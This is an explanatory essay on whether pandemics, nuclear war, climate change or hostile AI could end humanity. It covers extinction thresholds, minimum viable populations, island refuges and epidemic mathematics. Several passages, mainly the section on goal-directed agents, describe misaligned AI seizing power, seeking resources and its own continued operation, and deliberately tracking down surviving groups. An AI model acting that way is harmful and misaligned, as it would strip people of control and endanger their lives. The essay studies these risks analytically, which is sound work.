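# Could pandemics, nuclear war, climate change or hostile AI cause human extinction?

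## What counts as human extinction

Human extinction is the death of every human being, or a fall to so few people that the species cannot recover. Natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions could in principle cause it, but humans have survived these hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) took that record as a reason to think natural hazards are unlikely to cause extinction in the next hundred years. He attributed most of the risk to human activity, above all to new technologies that humanity has no record of surviving. Discussion now focuses mainly on pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) that acts against human interests.

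A one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among its signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (the two most cited computer scientists), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The statement uses "extinction" only for AI. It describes pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale" risks, which is a much lower threshold than extinction, so one can sign it without believing that all three could cause human extinction.

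When a team at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, studied whether AI could cause human extinction, it considered only outcomes in which every human died. The team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, as Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Most public argument is less strict. People trade figures for "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, without agreeing on what doom means. Some mean that everybody dies, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, was talking about literal extinction when he said in September 2026 that he and others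 "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

### Catastrophe, collapse and disempowerment

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending the species. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set the threshold at more than 10% of humans dying within five years, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. With 8.2 billion people alive, that means over 820 million deaths. There may be no example in recorded history. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. Neither came close to ending the species, so a disaster can kill twice the tournament's threshold and still be far from causing extinction.

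Luisa Rodriguez, in an analysis funded by the Forethought Foundation, defines civilisational collapse as an event in which nearly all of the world's critical systems stop producing their usual output at the same time, for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government. A high death toll alone would not qualify. Rodriguez doubts that a pandemic that killed half of humanity but left infrastructure intact would cause collapse, because the four billion survivors could probably keep these systems running in at least some regions. Some of the researchers whose views she reports disagree, because they think modern supply chains are too fragile. Collapse would not necessarily cause extinction, since people lived without any of these systems for most of their history.

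Bostrom's term *existential catastrophe* overlaps with extinction but does not mean the same thing. An existential catastrophe happens if intelligent life that began on Earth either dies out too early or survives but permanently loses most of the worthwhile future it could have had. If civilisation collapsed and never rebuilt, Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe even if millions of people lived on for a very long time. Conversely, *Homo sapiens* could go extinct without anything having gone wrong, if our descendants altered themselves so far that they could no longer interbreed with people of today. The philosopher Hilary Greaves adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe makes human extinction certain eventually, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe.

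This matters when comparing published figures. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a standard source, gives probabilities for existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hadshar notes that this is strictly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction. Estimates of existential catastrophe also include futures in which many people are alive.

Humans can be disempowered without anyone dying. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic means of regaining it, and they allow that people might remain alive and prosperous throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts the usual scenario, in which AI systems seize control quickly, with newer ones in which humans lose control gradually. Jan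 Kulveit and colleagues describe the best known of these in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that ordinary improvements in AI could displace people from the institutions that now depend on them, without any AI plotting to take over, and that those institutions would then slowly stop serving human interests.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, because human flourishing uses many resources that something else might claim. But extinction is a further step and needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that anyone who argues from severe disruption to extinction has to show why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail, and that good evidence for an early step in the chain does not automatically support the last one.

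The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for distinguishing extinction from a catastrophe that leaves some survivors, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the existing population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He supposed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far larger. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so almost all of its history could still be ahead. One per cent of 8.2 billion is 82 million people, about the population of Germany, and they could have descendants. Even if one rejects Parfit's weighing of future lives, killing everyone is a different event from killing 99%, and the conditions required for it are different.

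How much people seem to disagree also varies with the outcome they are asked about. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and generalists in the tournament argued for four months without either side materially changing the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When both groups were asked whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, their medians were 40% and 30%. The second question had both a longer horizon and a broader outcome, so nobody can tell how much each contributed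 to the convergence.

### Where studies draw the line

Forecasters need a threshold that a judge could apply. The tournament's 169 participants, a mix of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions), estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 or 2100. A world with 4,000 living people would therefore count as extinct. Because this definition also includes literal extinction, a person's forecast of literal extinction should be no higher than their forecast on this question for the same date. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked about "human extinction" with no further details, and Hadshar warns that the two sets of answers rest on slightly different definitions.

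In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt counts extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of AI systems taking power, as a result of the takeover.

The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose AI systems take over in 2060, 3,000 people are alive in 2100, and their descendants are still alive in 2360. The tournament's judges would count this as extinction, but Greenblatt would not. If instead 50,000 people are alive in 2100 and the takeover causes the population to die out by 2250, Greenblatt would count it as extinction, but every tournament question would already have closed with the answer "no".

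Greenblatt's definition of death is also unusual. He counts people as dead if AI has changed them, without their informed consent, into somebody extremely different or in some way they would consider as bad as dying. If that happened to everybody, it would count as extinction under his test even if eight billion people were still physically alive. He excludes people who choose to have their minds copied into computers, and a humanity that made an informed decision to come to an end. These clauses are useful for thinking about what very powerful AI might do to people. They have no use in a study of nuclear winter, and the 300-year period starts only with a takeover, so nobody could apply this test unchanged to pandemics, nuclear war or climate change.

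There is also some disagreement about whether humanity is extinct if people are still alive but the population cannot recover. Sienicki and Sienicki consider extinction complete only when no living members of the species remain. They treat losing the ability to reproduce as a separate event that may or may not lead to extinction. On this view, humanity would not be extinct while ten elderly people survived in a shelter. A threshold definition instead treats a population as lost once it is too small to recover. This is sensible for most purposes, but it requires knowing the smallest population that could recover.

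### The smallest population that can recover

Conservation biologists speak of a *minimum viable population*: the smallest group likely to persist for a stated time despite inbreeding, accidents and bad years. The oldest rule of thumb is the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. It rests on a simple result. A population loses a share of its genetic variation by chance in every generation, and that share is

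$$\frac{1}{2N_e}$$

where $N_e$ is the effective population size. At 50 the loss is 1% per generation, a rate at which animal breeders had found that they could keep a stock going for a while. At 500 it is 0.1%, slow enough, Franklin reasoned, for new mutations to make up for it. So 50 guards against inbreeding in the short run and 500 keeps a population able to adapt in the long run.

Both numbers are effective population sizes, not headcounts. A population's effective size is the size of an idealised population that mates at random and would lose genetic variation at the same speed. Real populations need more members than this because they include children and old people, and because some adults have many offspring while others have none. If effective size is a tenth of the headcount, as biologists often assume for wild animals, an effective size of 500 means 5,000 living individuals.

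Other methods give larger numbers because they account for droughts, epidemics and runs of bad luck as well as genetics, and they often require a very high chance of survival over many generations. In 2007, Lochran Traill, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook collected three decades of such published estimates for over 200 species and found a median of roughly 4,000 individuals.

For humans, the closest calculations come from people who plan voyages to other stars, on which a founding crew would have to reproduce for centuries. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended a crew of between 14,000 and 44,000. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a journey of more than six thousand years and arrived at a crew of 98. They assumed regulated births and a ban on pairings between relatives, while Smith wanted enough people to keep most of humanity's genetic variety and to absorb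 a disaster on the way. Survivors of a catastrophe would have neither a breeding plan nor a sealed ship, so 98 is surely too low for them, but Smith's aim of preserving variety goes beyond what bare survival requires.

Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000 people, assuming a sufficient balance of the sexes, and Vermeer speaks of a few thousand. The tournament's 5,000 is therefore on the cautious side of the estimates for people, though it does not exceed all of them. A group that falls below the threshold would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez notes that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today trace their ancestry to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their descendants have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew quickly, so a narrow genetic base need not be fatal. However, those 350 people lived on a continent full of farmers and traders, and survivors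 of a global catastrophe would have no such neighbours. Hunger or an epidemic would probably kill a group of a few hundred long before inbreeding did.

### Counting the survivors

Two quantities decide how many people a cause of death leaves alive. *Reach* is the share of people it gets to at all, and *lethality* is the share of those people who die. Divide humanity into groups, such as countries, islands or the crews of submarines, and write $n_i$ for the size of group $i$, $r_i$ for the reach within it and $\ell_i$ for the lethality. The expected number of survivors is

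$$S = \sum_i n_i\,(1 - r_i\,\ell_i)$$

If a catastrophe reached every group equally and was equally lethal in each, only the overall death rate would matter. The figures below assume a population of 8.2 billion.

| Share of humanity dead | Survivors | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.38 billion | the tournament's line for a catastrophe |
| 99% | 82 million | Parfit's first nuclear war |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | |
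| 99.999% | 82,000 | |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 | the tournament's line for extinction |

An event that barely counts as a catastrophe under the tournament's definitions leaves about 1.5 million times as many survivors as one that barely counts as extinction. Even a death rate of 99.99% would leave more people than live in many small countries. Each further nine in the death rate, such as going from 99.99% to 99.999%, divides the number of survivors by ten.

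Reach and lethality look interchangeable in the formula, but they fail in different ways. The surviving share of a group splits into two parts:

$$1 - r\ell = (1 - r) + r\,(1 - \ell)$$

The survivors of a catastrophe include the people it never reached and the people it reached but did not kill. Suppose a disease infects everyone except 820,000 people in isolated places. If it kills 99% of those it infects, nearly 83 million people survive. If it kills 99.99%, about 1.6 million survive. Even if it kills 100%, the 820,000 people it never reached survive. An argument for extinction based only on lethality therefore leaves out the people the cause doesn't reach.

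A worldwide death rate doesn't show where the survivors are, and their location affects whether humanity recovers. If 8,200 people survived and deaths were spread evenly, one person in a million would be left. A city of ten million would have ten survivors and a country of five million would have five, most of them unable to find each other, and the species would very likely die out. If the same number survived because they all lived on one remote island that the catastrophe missed, they would still have families, boats, fields and people who know how to use them, and their prospects would be far better. Real disasters resemble the island case more than the even one, and Rodriguez finds it extremely difficult to come up with a catastrophe that would affect the whole world uniformly.

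Averaging over possible outcomes can also mislead. A cause that is certain to kill 99% of humanity leaves 82 million people alive. A cause with a 99% chance of killing everybody and a 1% chance of killing nobody leaves the same number on average. The formula therefore returns the same $S$ for both, even though the first never causes extinction and the second does 99% of the time. The probability of extinction is the probability that every group fails to survive, which depends on whether the groups share a common weakness.

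### Goal-directed agents

Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change are non-targeted catastrophes, meaning that they kill without aiming at extinction and do not adjust to who is left. Nuclear war fits less neatly because people aim the warheads, but they aim them at an enemy rather than the species, and the wind determines where the smoke goes. A *goal-directed agent*, by contrast, chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal and changes them when they fail, as a human hunter does, or a chess program within the limits of the board. *Misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and an *AI takeover* is the event in which such systems gain effectively all power over human affairs. Redwood Research's notes exclude cases where AIs acquire that power through trades with people that the AIs largely honour. None of this requires consciousness or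 hatred. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that more resources and continued operation can help a system achieve aims that have nothing to do with people, although whether a given system would seek either depends on how it is built and what constrains it.

A takeover is a form of disempowerment that people could survive, and Greenblatt thinks literal extinction is the less likely result. But an agent trying to kill everyone could, in principle, identify the surviving groups and raise $r_i$ specifically for them, which a virus or cloud of soot cannot do. Astral Codex Ten suggests this ability as a possible reason why the tournament's participants gave AI the highest extinction risk of any cause they considered.

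## Isolated populations, islands and refuges

People can survive a global catastrophe through isolation, protection or resilience. *Isolation* means that the cause of death never reaches them, for example because nobody carries a disease to their remote island. *Protection* means that it arrives but people keep it out, for example with quarantine or a sealed shelter. *Resilience* means that it strikes a group but enough of them recover to carry on. Isolation and protection lower reach, while resilience lowers lethality. A place can have one of these without the others. A village deep in the Amazon is isolated, but it has no protection if a sick stranger arrives. Switzerland is in the middle of a crowded continent, but it has shelter places for everyone who lives there.

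### People who already live apart

Survival International, a campaign group for indigenous peoples, counted 196 uncontacted groups in 2025, most of them in the Amazon basin. These "uncontacted" peoples have generally met outsiders at least once and now prefer to be left alone, as the philosopher Nick Beckstead notes in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). They feed themselves and could carry on if world trade stopped. But many of the groups probably have no more than a few hundred people, which is near or below the minimum viable population. They also lack immunity to common diseases, so isolation is almost their only protection against infection.

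About a thousand people spend the winter at research stations in Antarctica, some of which receive no ship or aircraft for more than half the year. They would be safe from a disease that broke out elsewhere after the last flight. But their food comes from outside, and if no ship returned they would have to leave or starve. Submarine crews would run out of food sooner. According to Beckstead, the United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each with a crew of over 100 and able to stay underwater for more than 90 days. The boats are never all at sea at once, but if they were, they would carry roughly 6,000 people, most of them men.

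Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic, has a little over 200 inhabitants, and their nearest neighbours live more than 2,000 kilometres away. They fish, grow potatoes and keep livestock, so they could probably feed themselves. But in 1961 a volcanic eruption forced everyone to leave for England, and after a global catastrophe they might have nowhere to go. Pitcairn, in the Pacific, has only around 40 people, which is too few to sustain a population.

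The uncontacted peoples and a few small farming and fishing islands could survive alone for some time, but any one of them might die out through bad luck. Antarctic and submarine crews could only wait out a short danger and then join other survivors. Iceland, with nearly 400,000 people, and New Zealand, with more than five million, are large enough that inbreeding and local accidents would not threaten them. But both have international airports, so they would have to rely on protective measures.

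### Influenza in the Pacific, 1918–19

The 1918 influenza pandemic provides the best historical test of whether islands can protect themselves. For *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008) searched archives and medical journals and found information on border control for 11 of 25 South Pacific jurisdictions. They called a quarantine strict if officials monitored everyone on board for at least a day before anyone could land. The table shows the four jurisdictions that met that standard alongside four that did not.

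| Jurisdiction | Border control | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | strict, 5 days | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | strict, 7 days | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Continental Australia | strict, 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | strict, 7 days | July 1921 | under 10 |
| New Zealand | none | 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | partial | 1918 | 52 |
| Tahiti | partial | 1918 | 190 |
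| Western Samoa | none | 1918 | 220 |

Influenza killed about a fifth of Western Samoa's people, while American Samoa, with a population of around 8,000, recorded no influenza deaths even after the virus eventually arrived. Fiji and Tahiti routinely let passengers without symptoms ashore, which failed to keep the virus out of either place. New Caledonia escaped because Australia held outbound ships for seven days before they sailed.

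Quarantine doesn't explain all the difference in deaths. New Zealand had no systematic border control and still lost a far smaller share of its people than Fiji did. McLeod and colleagues could not separate the effect of quarantine from those of poverty, crowding and earlier immunity, and they suggest that the virus may have become milder by the time it reached places that delayed it. Delay would help less against a disease that stayed just as lethal.

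Most attempts elsewhere did worse. According to *Back to the Future*, a review of the lessons of 1918, many countries imposed maritime quarantine, but the virus was already in the country or came ashore with people who had no symptoms yet. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* lists parts of Iceland and Yerba Buena, an island off San Francisco, as other successes.

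Isolation without quarantine protected almost nobody from the 1918 influenza pandemic. The remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji are the only part of the South Pacific for which McLeod and colleagues found no reported arrival of the disease between 1918 and 1922. Ships reached everywhere else, and aircraft have since made the region much less remote. By 2009, commercial airlines served every Pacific territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*.

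### The last places COVID-19 reached

COVID-19 reached Antarctica in December 2020, when dozens of people connected with a Chilean base tested positive. Several Pacific states, though normally far easier to visit, kept it out for much longer by closing their borders. The Federated States of Micronesia had no community outbreak until July 2022, and Tuvalu had none until November. Tokelau, three atolls with about 1,500 people and no airport, reported its first cases that December. The delay gave these places time to vaccinate most adults before the virus spread.

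A large territory with land borders can be a refuge from a pandemic. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2022) examine China and Western Australia. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 49 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 8,011 in the Australian state of New South Wales. COVID-19 first spread in China, which has the world's longest land border, yet China officially reported only 9 cases per 100,000. Outside modellers put the figure at about 1,358, still far below their estimate of nearly 99,000 for the United States. Baum and Adams conclude that a refuge can tolerate some infection if it can suppress outbreaks. They distinguish "open" refuges, which keep some contact with the outside, from "closed" ones, which allow none.

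Western Australia relaxed its borders in March 2022. China dropped its zero-COVID policy that December, and the virus spread through much of its population within weeks. Both had decided that the restrictions were no longer worth keeping. People facing a disease that killed most of its victims would presumably put up with more, but they would also have to keep ports, farms and hospitals working while the rest of the world collapsed, which neither place had to do.

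### Ranking island nations

In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, compared 20 sovereign island states with no land borders and more than 250,000 people, a minimum that excludes places like Tristan da Cunha. They were looking for countries that could preserve a technological society and help rebuild others, though the human species could survive with much less.

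Boyd and Wilson extended the method in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), combining 14 indices into a single score. The indices include measures of education, military capability, health security and vulnerability to climate change. Australia ranked first, followed by New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba, according to a notice on Newswise. They also looked at how the islands fared in the early months of COVID-19 and found that those with fewer visitors and more distance from the nearest landmass tended to do better.

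The ranking predicted outcomes less well over two years. Baum and Adams found that official COVID-19 deaths among its ten highest-rated islands ranged from 1 per 100,000 people in New Zealand to 228 in Trinidad and Tobago, close to the 255 in the United States. A country can score well on the indices and still fail to close its borders in time. Boyd and Wilson had noted that they did not explore the speed of border closure, or whether part of a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, would make a better refuge than the whole.

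Loss of sunlight calls for different criteria, because closing borders does not keep out soot or volcanic dust high in the atmosphere. Boyd and Wilson first asked which island nations could still feed their own people through a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on other sources of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu are not among the top five for pandemics, but they have warm climates, small populations and many people who already grow their own food. New Zealand would have plenty to eat but relies on imported fuel and spare parts to run its farms and move the food. Boyd said in 2023 that he and his colleagues knew of no government plan for such an event, not even one that covered rationing.

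### Refuges that people might build

Some researchers propose building refuges where a small group could survive whatever happened outside. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) say a refuge should be isolated, secret and self-sufficient, and that people should live there all the time because a catastrophe might come without warning. It also needs enough people to repopulate the world, and a way to monitor conditions outside so that the occupants know when to leave. Their ideal is "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which means building underground, underwater or in space.

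Stored food takes up a large share of the space in a refuge, growing plants may require some connection to the surface, and chemically synthesised food may be unpleasant to eat. An underground refuge also overheats unless its builders can transfer waste heat elsewhere, such as into rock, groundwater or a glacier. Refuges in space would be very expensive, so Baum and colleagues suggest adding them to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

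The philosopher Karim Jebari argues that permanently occupied underground refuges would help protect humanity, even against dangers nobody has foreseen. He borrows the idea from safety engineering. Engineers divide a ship into compartments so that one leak cannot sink it, whatever causes the leak.

Beckstead is sceptical of refuges because one makes a difference only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help humanity recover in a way that survivors outside cannot. Few catastrophes meet all these conditions. Hostile AI could probably destroy a refuge easily. An earthquake would leave too many people alive elsewhere for a refuge to matter, and damage to the climate would outlast anybody's stay underground. The catastrophes most likely to leave survivors only in a refuge are an engineered pandemic and a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lived fallout, but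 Beckstead doubts that either would kill everyone outside.

Existing shelters also offer some of the protection that a new refuge would. Beckstead cites Swiss communal bunkers with room for the whole population plus a million more people, and food for four and a half months. One American company estimated that 10,000 people had access to its private shelters. Although these shelters were not designed to restart the human population (one American government bunker was originally all-male), they reduce the value of building another.

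Beckstead expects refuges to look like poor value per life saved, though they might look excellent to someone who gives great weight to future generations. He guesses that money would do more good in biosecurity, nuclear security or preparations to produce food in a crisis. He finds coordination the most promising argument for refuges. A refuge would hold a tiny share of the world's food and skills, but it might be the only place where a well-organised group had both. This argument seems right to me only for disasters in which people still have food but would otherwise fight over it, because coordination doesn't help people who have no food.

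### Food, skills and violence after a collapse

Most survivors of a catastrophe would be outside any refuge and would still have to live through the years that followed. Rodriguez examines how they might fare after disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity. She gives much weight to the grace period, a term she borrows from the writer Lewis Dartnell. During this period, survivors can use the food, fuel, tools, medicines and libraries the dead left behind while learning to farm or fish.

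The length of the grace period depends on how many people share the supplies. Four billion survivors would exhaust them in several months to a year. A few hundred million might have enough for a decade. For 800,000 people, there would be enough of even the scarcest goods for 50 years, so spoilage rather than quantity would limit how long they lasted. A smaller surviving population would therefore have an easier time at first, as long as people could reach the supplies.

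It is harder to judge whether survivors would have the skills they need. Well-equipped European explorers repeatedly starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because they did not know how to find or prepare the local food. Over a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic this way. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people now live by subsistence farming, and that the rest would have books. She found that a popular survival handbook contained almost all the knowledge the explorers had lacked. Many survivors might be unable to apply what they read, but only a few would have to succeed.

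Rodriguez expects a lot of violence while there are more people than the supplies can feed. She thinks it would mostly stop once there was enough to go round, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. Readers of her analysis objected that people also fight for revenge, or strike first because they fear that others will. This is a fair criticism, but it falls far short of showing that scattered groups without transport would hunt each other to extinction. She is more worried about survivors crowded into one small region, where a single weapon or natural disaster could reach them all.

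The survivors might also be too thinly spread to have children with anyone outside their own families. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, evenly distributed over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez thinks enough bands would find each other within a generation. They would meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and could signal with fires or salvaged radios. Her calculation leaves out mountains and oceans, and assumes people want to be found, which they might not if they feared infection.

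### How many deaths make extinction likely

Rodriguez uses a simple calculation to check her conclusions. If $n$ groups survive, and each has the same independent probability $p$ of dying out, the probability that all of them do is

$$P(\text{extinction}) = p^{\,n}$$

If 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of human extinction is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is 45%, though Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups that large. If each of these larger groups has a 90% chance of dying out, the highest figure she would accept, the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

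Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between a death toll of 99.999%, leaving about 80,000 people, and 99.9999%, leaving about 8,000. The formula gives a similar range if the survivors live in groups of 1,000 and each group again has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is then 45% with 80 groups and 92% with eight.

The weak point is independence. Let $c$ be the probability of some shared disaster that kills every group, such as a long failure of harvests everywhere. Then

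$$P(\text{extinction}) = c + (1-c)\,p^{\,n}$$

and extra groups cannot push the result below $c$. If $c$ is 5%, the chance of extinction with 800 groups is about 5%, rather than 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez says plainly that correlation would make her figures too low. She also worries that she has underestimated how often droughts, storms and epidemics would strike, and that groups might avoid each other for a whole generation. She reports spending only an hour or two on some of these questions, so her range is best read as an informed guess.

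One reader thought Rodriguez was too gloomy about a pandemic that killed half of humanity, since it would double the food and farmland available to each survivor. Another thought that fear of infection could keep workers at home and leave people cooperating only in groups of a hundred or so. David Denkenberger, who co-wrote the refuge proposal, does not expect extinction even after a severe loss of sunlight, but he told Rodriguez that he considers the probability "non-negligible".

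### Would a disaster stop just short of everyone?

Refuges, and most of what Rodriguez says about small groups, are relevant only if a disaster might leave a few thousand people alive rather than billions or nobody. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, tried to estimate how likely that is. The sizes of many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of an event with severity $S$ above some level $s$ is

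$$P(S > s) = k\,s^{-\alpha}$$

Here $k$ sets how common the events are overall, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly they become rarer as their size increases. Hanson uses an $\alpha$ of 0.41 for deaths in war, so each doubling in size makes a war only about 25% rarer, and the largest wars account for most of the expected deaths. For terrorist attacks $\alpha$ is 1.4, and most of the expected deaths come from the many small attacks.

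The law has to break down somewhere, because a disaster cannot kill more people than exist. Hanson considers two ways this could happen. Write $T$ for the total population and $D$ for the number who die. With a hard cutoff, the death toll rises along the power law until everybody is dead:

$$D = \min(S, T)$$

With a soft cutoff, some people are much harder to kill than others, because they live far away, have supplies or are unusually healthy:

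$$\frac{1}{D} = \frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{T}$$

A disaster whose severity equals the whole population kills everyone under the hard cutoff and half under the soft one. Even at ten times that severity, one person in eleven survives under the soft cutoff.

Projecting from past wars, Hanson estimates that with the hard cutoff, war has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing everyone. With the soft cutoff, that chance is below 1 in 3 million, and the chance of leaving fewer than 100 people is 1 in 500,000. No war has killed more than a small fraction of humanity, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. The variety of places where people live supports the soft cutoff, at least for disasters that nobody deliberately directs. Beckstead also objects to extending power laws this far without checking for physical limits. For example, rocks break before an earthquake can become a global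 catastrophe, even if the curve implies that such an earthquake is possible.

If the cutoff between survival and extinction is sharp, refuges are nearly useless, because hardly any disaster would stop close to it. If the cutoff is gradual, a small refuge could determine whether humanity survives. Hanson assumes that 100 people living close together would be enough, partly because genetic studies suggest that about 70 founders settled the Americas and a similar number settled Polynesia. This assumption is optimistic, since we know only about founding groups that succeeded. He would fill refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because 100 people cannot run an industrial economy. Beckstead replies that plenty of people with those skills would probably survive outside refuges anyway.

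### What distance protects against

A remote location helps most against threats that need a carrier, such as infection, which an island can avoid by turning ships away. It doesn't keep out cold or heat, which arrive through the atmosphere, although a remote place may happen to be cool or to have good fishing. Remoteness also gives less protection against an agent that looks for survivors, such as a hostile AI, because it can go to places that no traveller would visit.

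| Cause | What isolation does | What survivors also need |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Prevents exposure for as long as no carrier arrives | Closed borders, and supplies to last until the danger passes |
| Famine | Keeps hungry outsiders away from local food, but does not prevent crop failure | Stored food, fishing, or a climate where something still grows |
| Heat | Almost nothing | High latitude or altitude, water and crops that tolerate the new climate |
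| Deliberate search | Delays discovery | Concealment or defence, or a searcher that gives up |

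## Why natural pandemics leave survivors

An infection spreads only while infected people keep meeting people who can still catch it. Each new case leaves fewer people to infect, so an epidemic slows as it grows and normally ends before everyone has had the disease. Some people therefore escape infection even in crowded cities, without isolating themselves.

How many people escape infection depends mainly on the *basic reproduction number*, $R_0$, which is the average number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. An outbreak dies out if $R_0$ is below 1. If it is above 1, cases multiply until the share of people who are still susceptible falls to $1/R_0$, when each case leads to just one more. With an $R_0$ of 3, this happens when a third of the population is still susceptible. New infections continue for some time afterwards, in falling numbers, because many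 people are already ill and still infecting others.

### How many people an epidemic misses

Suppose that everybody mixes at random, nobody changes their behaviour and nobody catches the disease twice. Let $z$ be the share of the population that has caught it by the end. Each of these people makes infectious contact with $R_0$ others on average, so over the whole epidemic the average person receives $R_0 z$ such contacts. If the contacts fall at random, a person's chance of receiving none is $e^{-R_0 z}$. Everyone else catches the disease, so

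$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

Epidemiologists call this the final-size equation. The table applies it to 8.2 billion people. The last column shows how many people would survive if the disease killed 99% of those it infected, counting both the 1% who recovered and the people who never caught it.

| $R_0$ | Share never infected | People never infected | Survivors if 99% of the infected die |
|---|---|---|---|
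| 3 | 6% | 490 million | 565 million |
| 6 | 0.25% | 21 million | 102 million |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,500 | 82 million |

An $R_0$ of 15 is high but plausible, since textbooks usually give measles a value between 12 and 18. At an $R_0$ of 15, only 2,500 people escape infection, half the tournament's threshold for extinction. If such a disease also killed everyone it infected, the equation would seem to predict human extinction.

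That prediction assumes that everybody mixes at random, so a herder in Mongolia is as likely to infect a stranger in São Paulo as a member of the family. If 1% of humanity, or 82 million people, had a fifth as many contacts as everyone else, then at an $R_0$ of 15 each of them would receive about three infectious contacts on average, and 5% of them would receive none. This small change would raise the number of uninfected people from 2,500 to about four million. Real communities differ far more than this. A community that no infected person enters has no cases, however high $R_0$ is. Strict quarantine spared American Samoa in this way in 1918.

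People also try to avoid infection when they know a disease is spreading. If everyone cut their contacts by 80% from the start, a disease with an $R_0$ of 15 would spread as if its $R_0$ were 3, and 490 million people would escape infection. A cut of more than 93% would stop it from spreading. People would struggle to keep this up because they need food and medical care, and if they gave up while the infection was still circulating, cases would rise again. But a very deadly disease would shut down many of the flights, offices and markets where people meet, which would reduce contact even among people who weren't trying to avoid it.

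### When a disease can destroy its host

The same logic applies to animals. *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (De Castro and Bolker, 2005) starts from the result that, in the simplest models, a parasite always dies out before its host. These models assume that the parasite lives in only one species and that its transmission is *density-dependent*, meaning that infected animals meet fewer healthy ones as the population shrinks. Below some threshold density, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the infection disappears while some hosts are still alive. Measles shows a related effect in people. In 1966, the epidemiologist Francis Black found that it could not persist on islands with fewer than about 500,000 inhabitants, because it ran out of susceptible people and vanished until a traveller brought it back.

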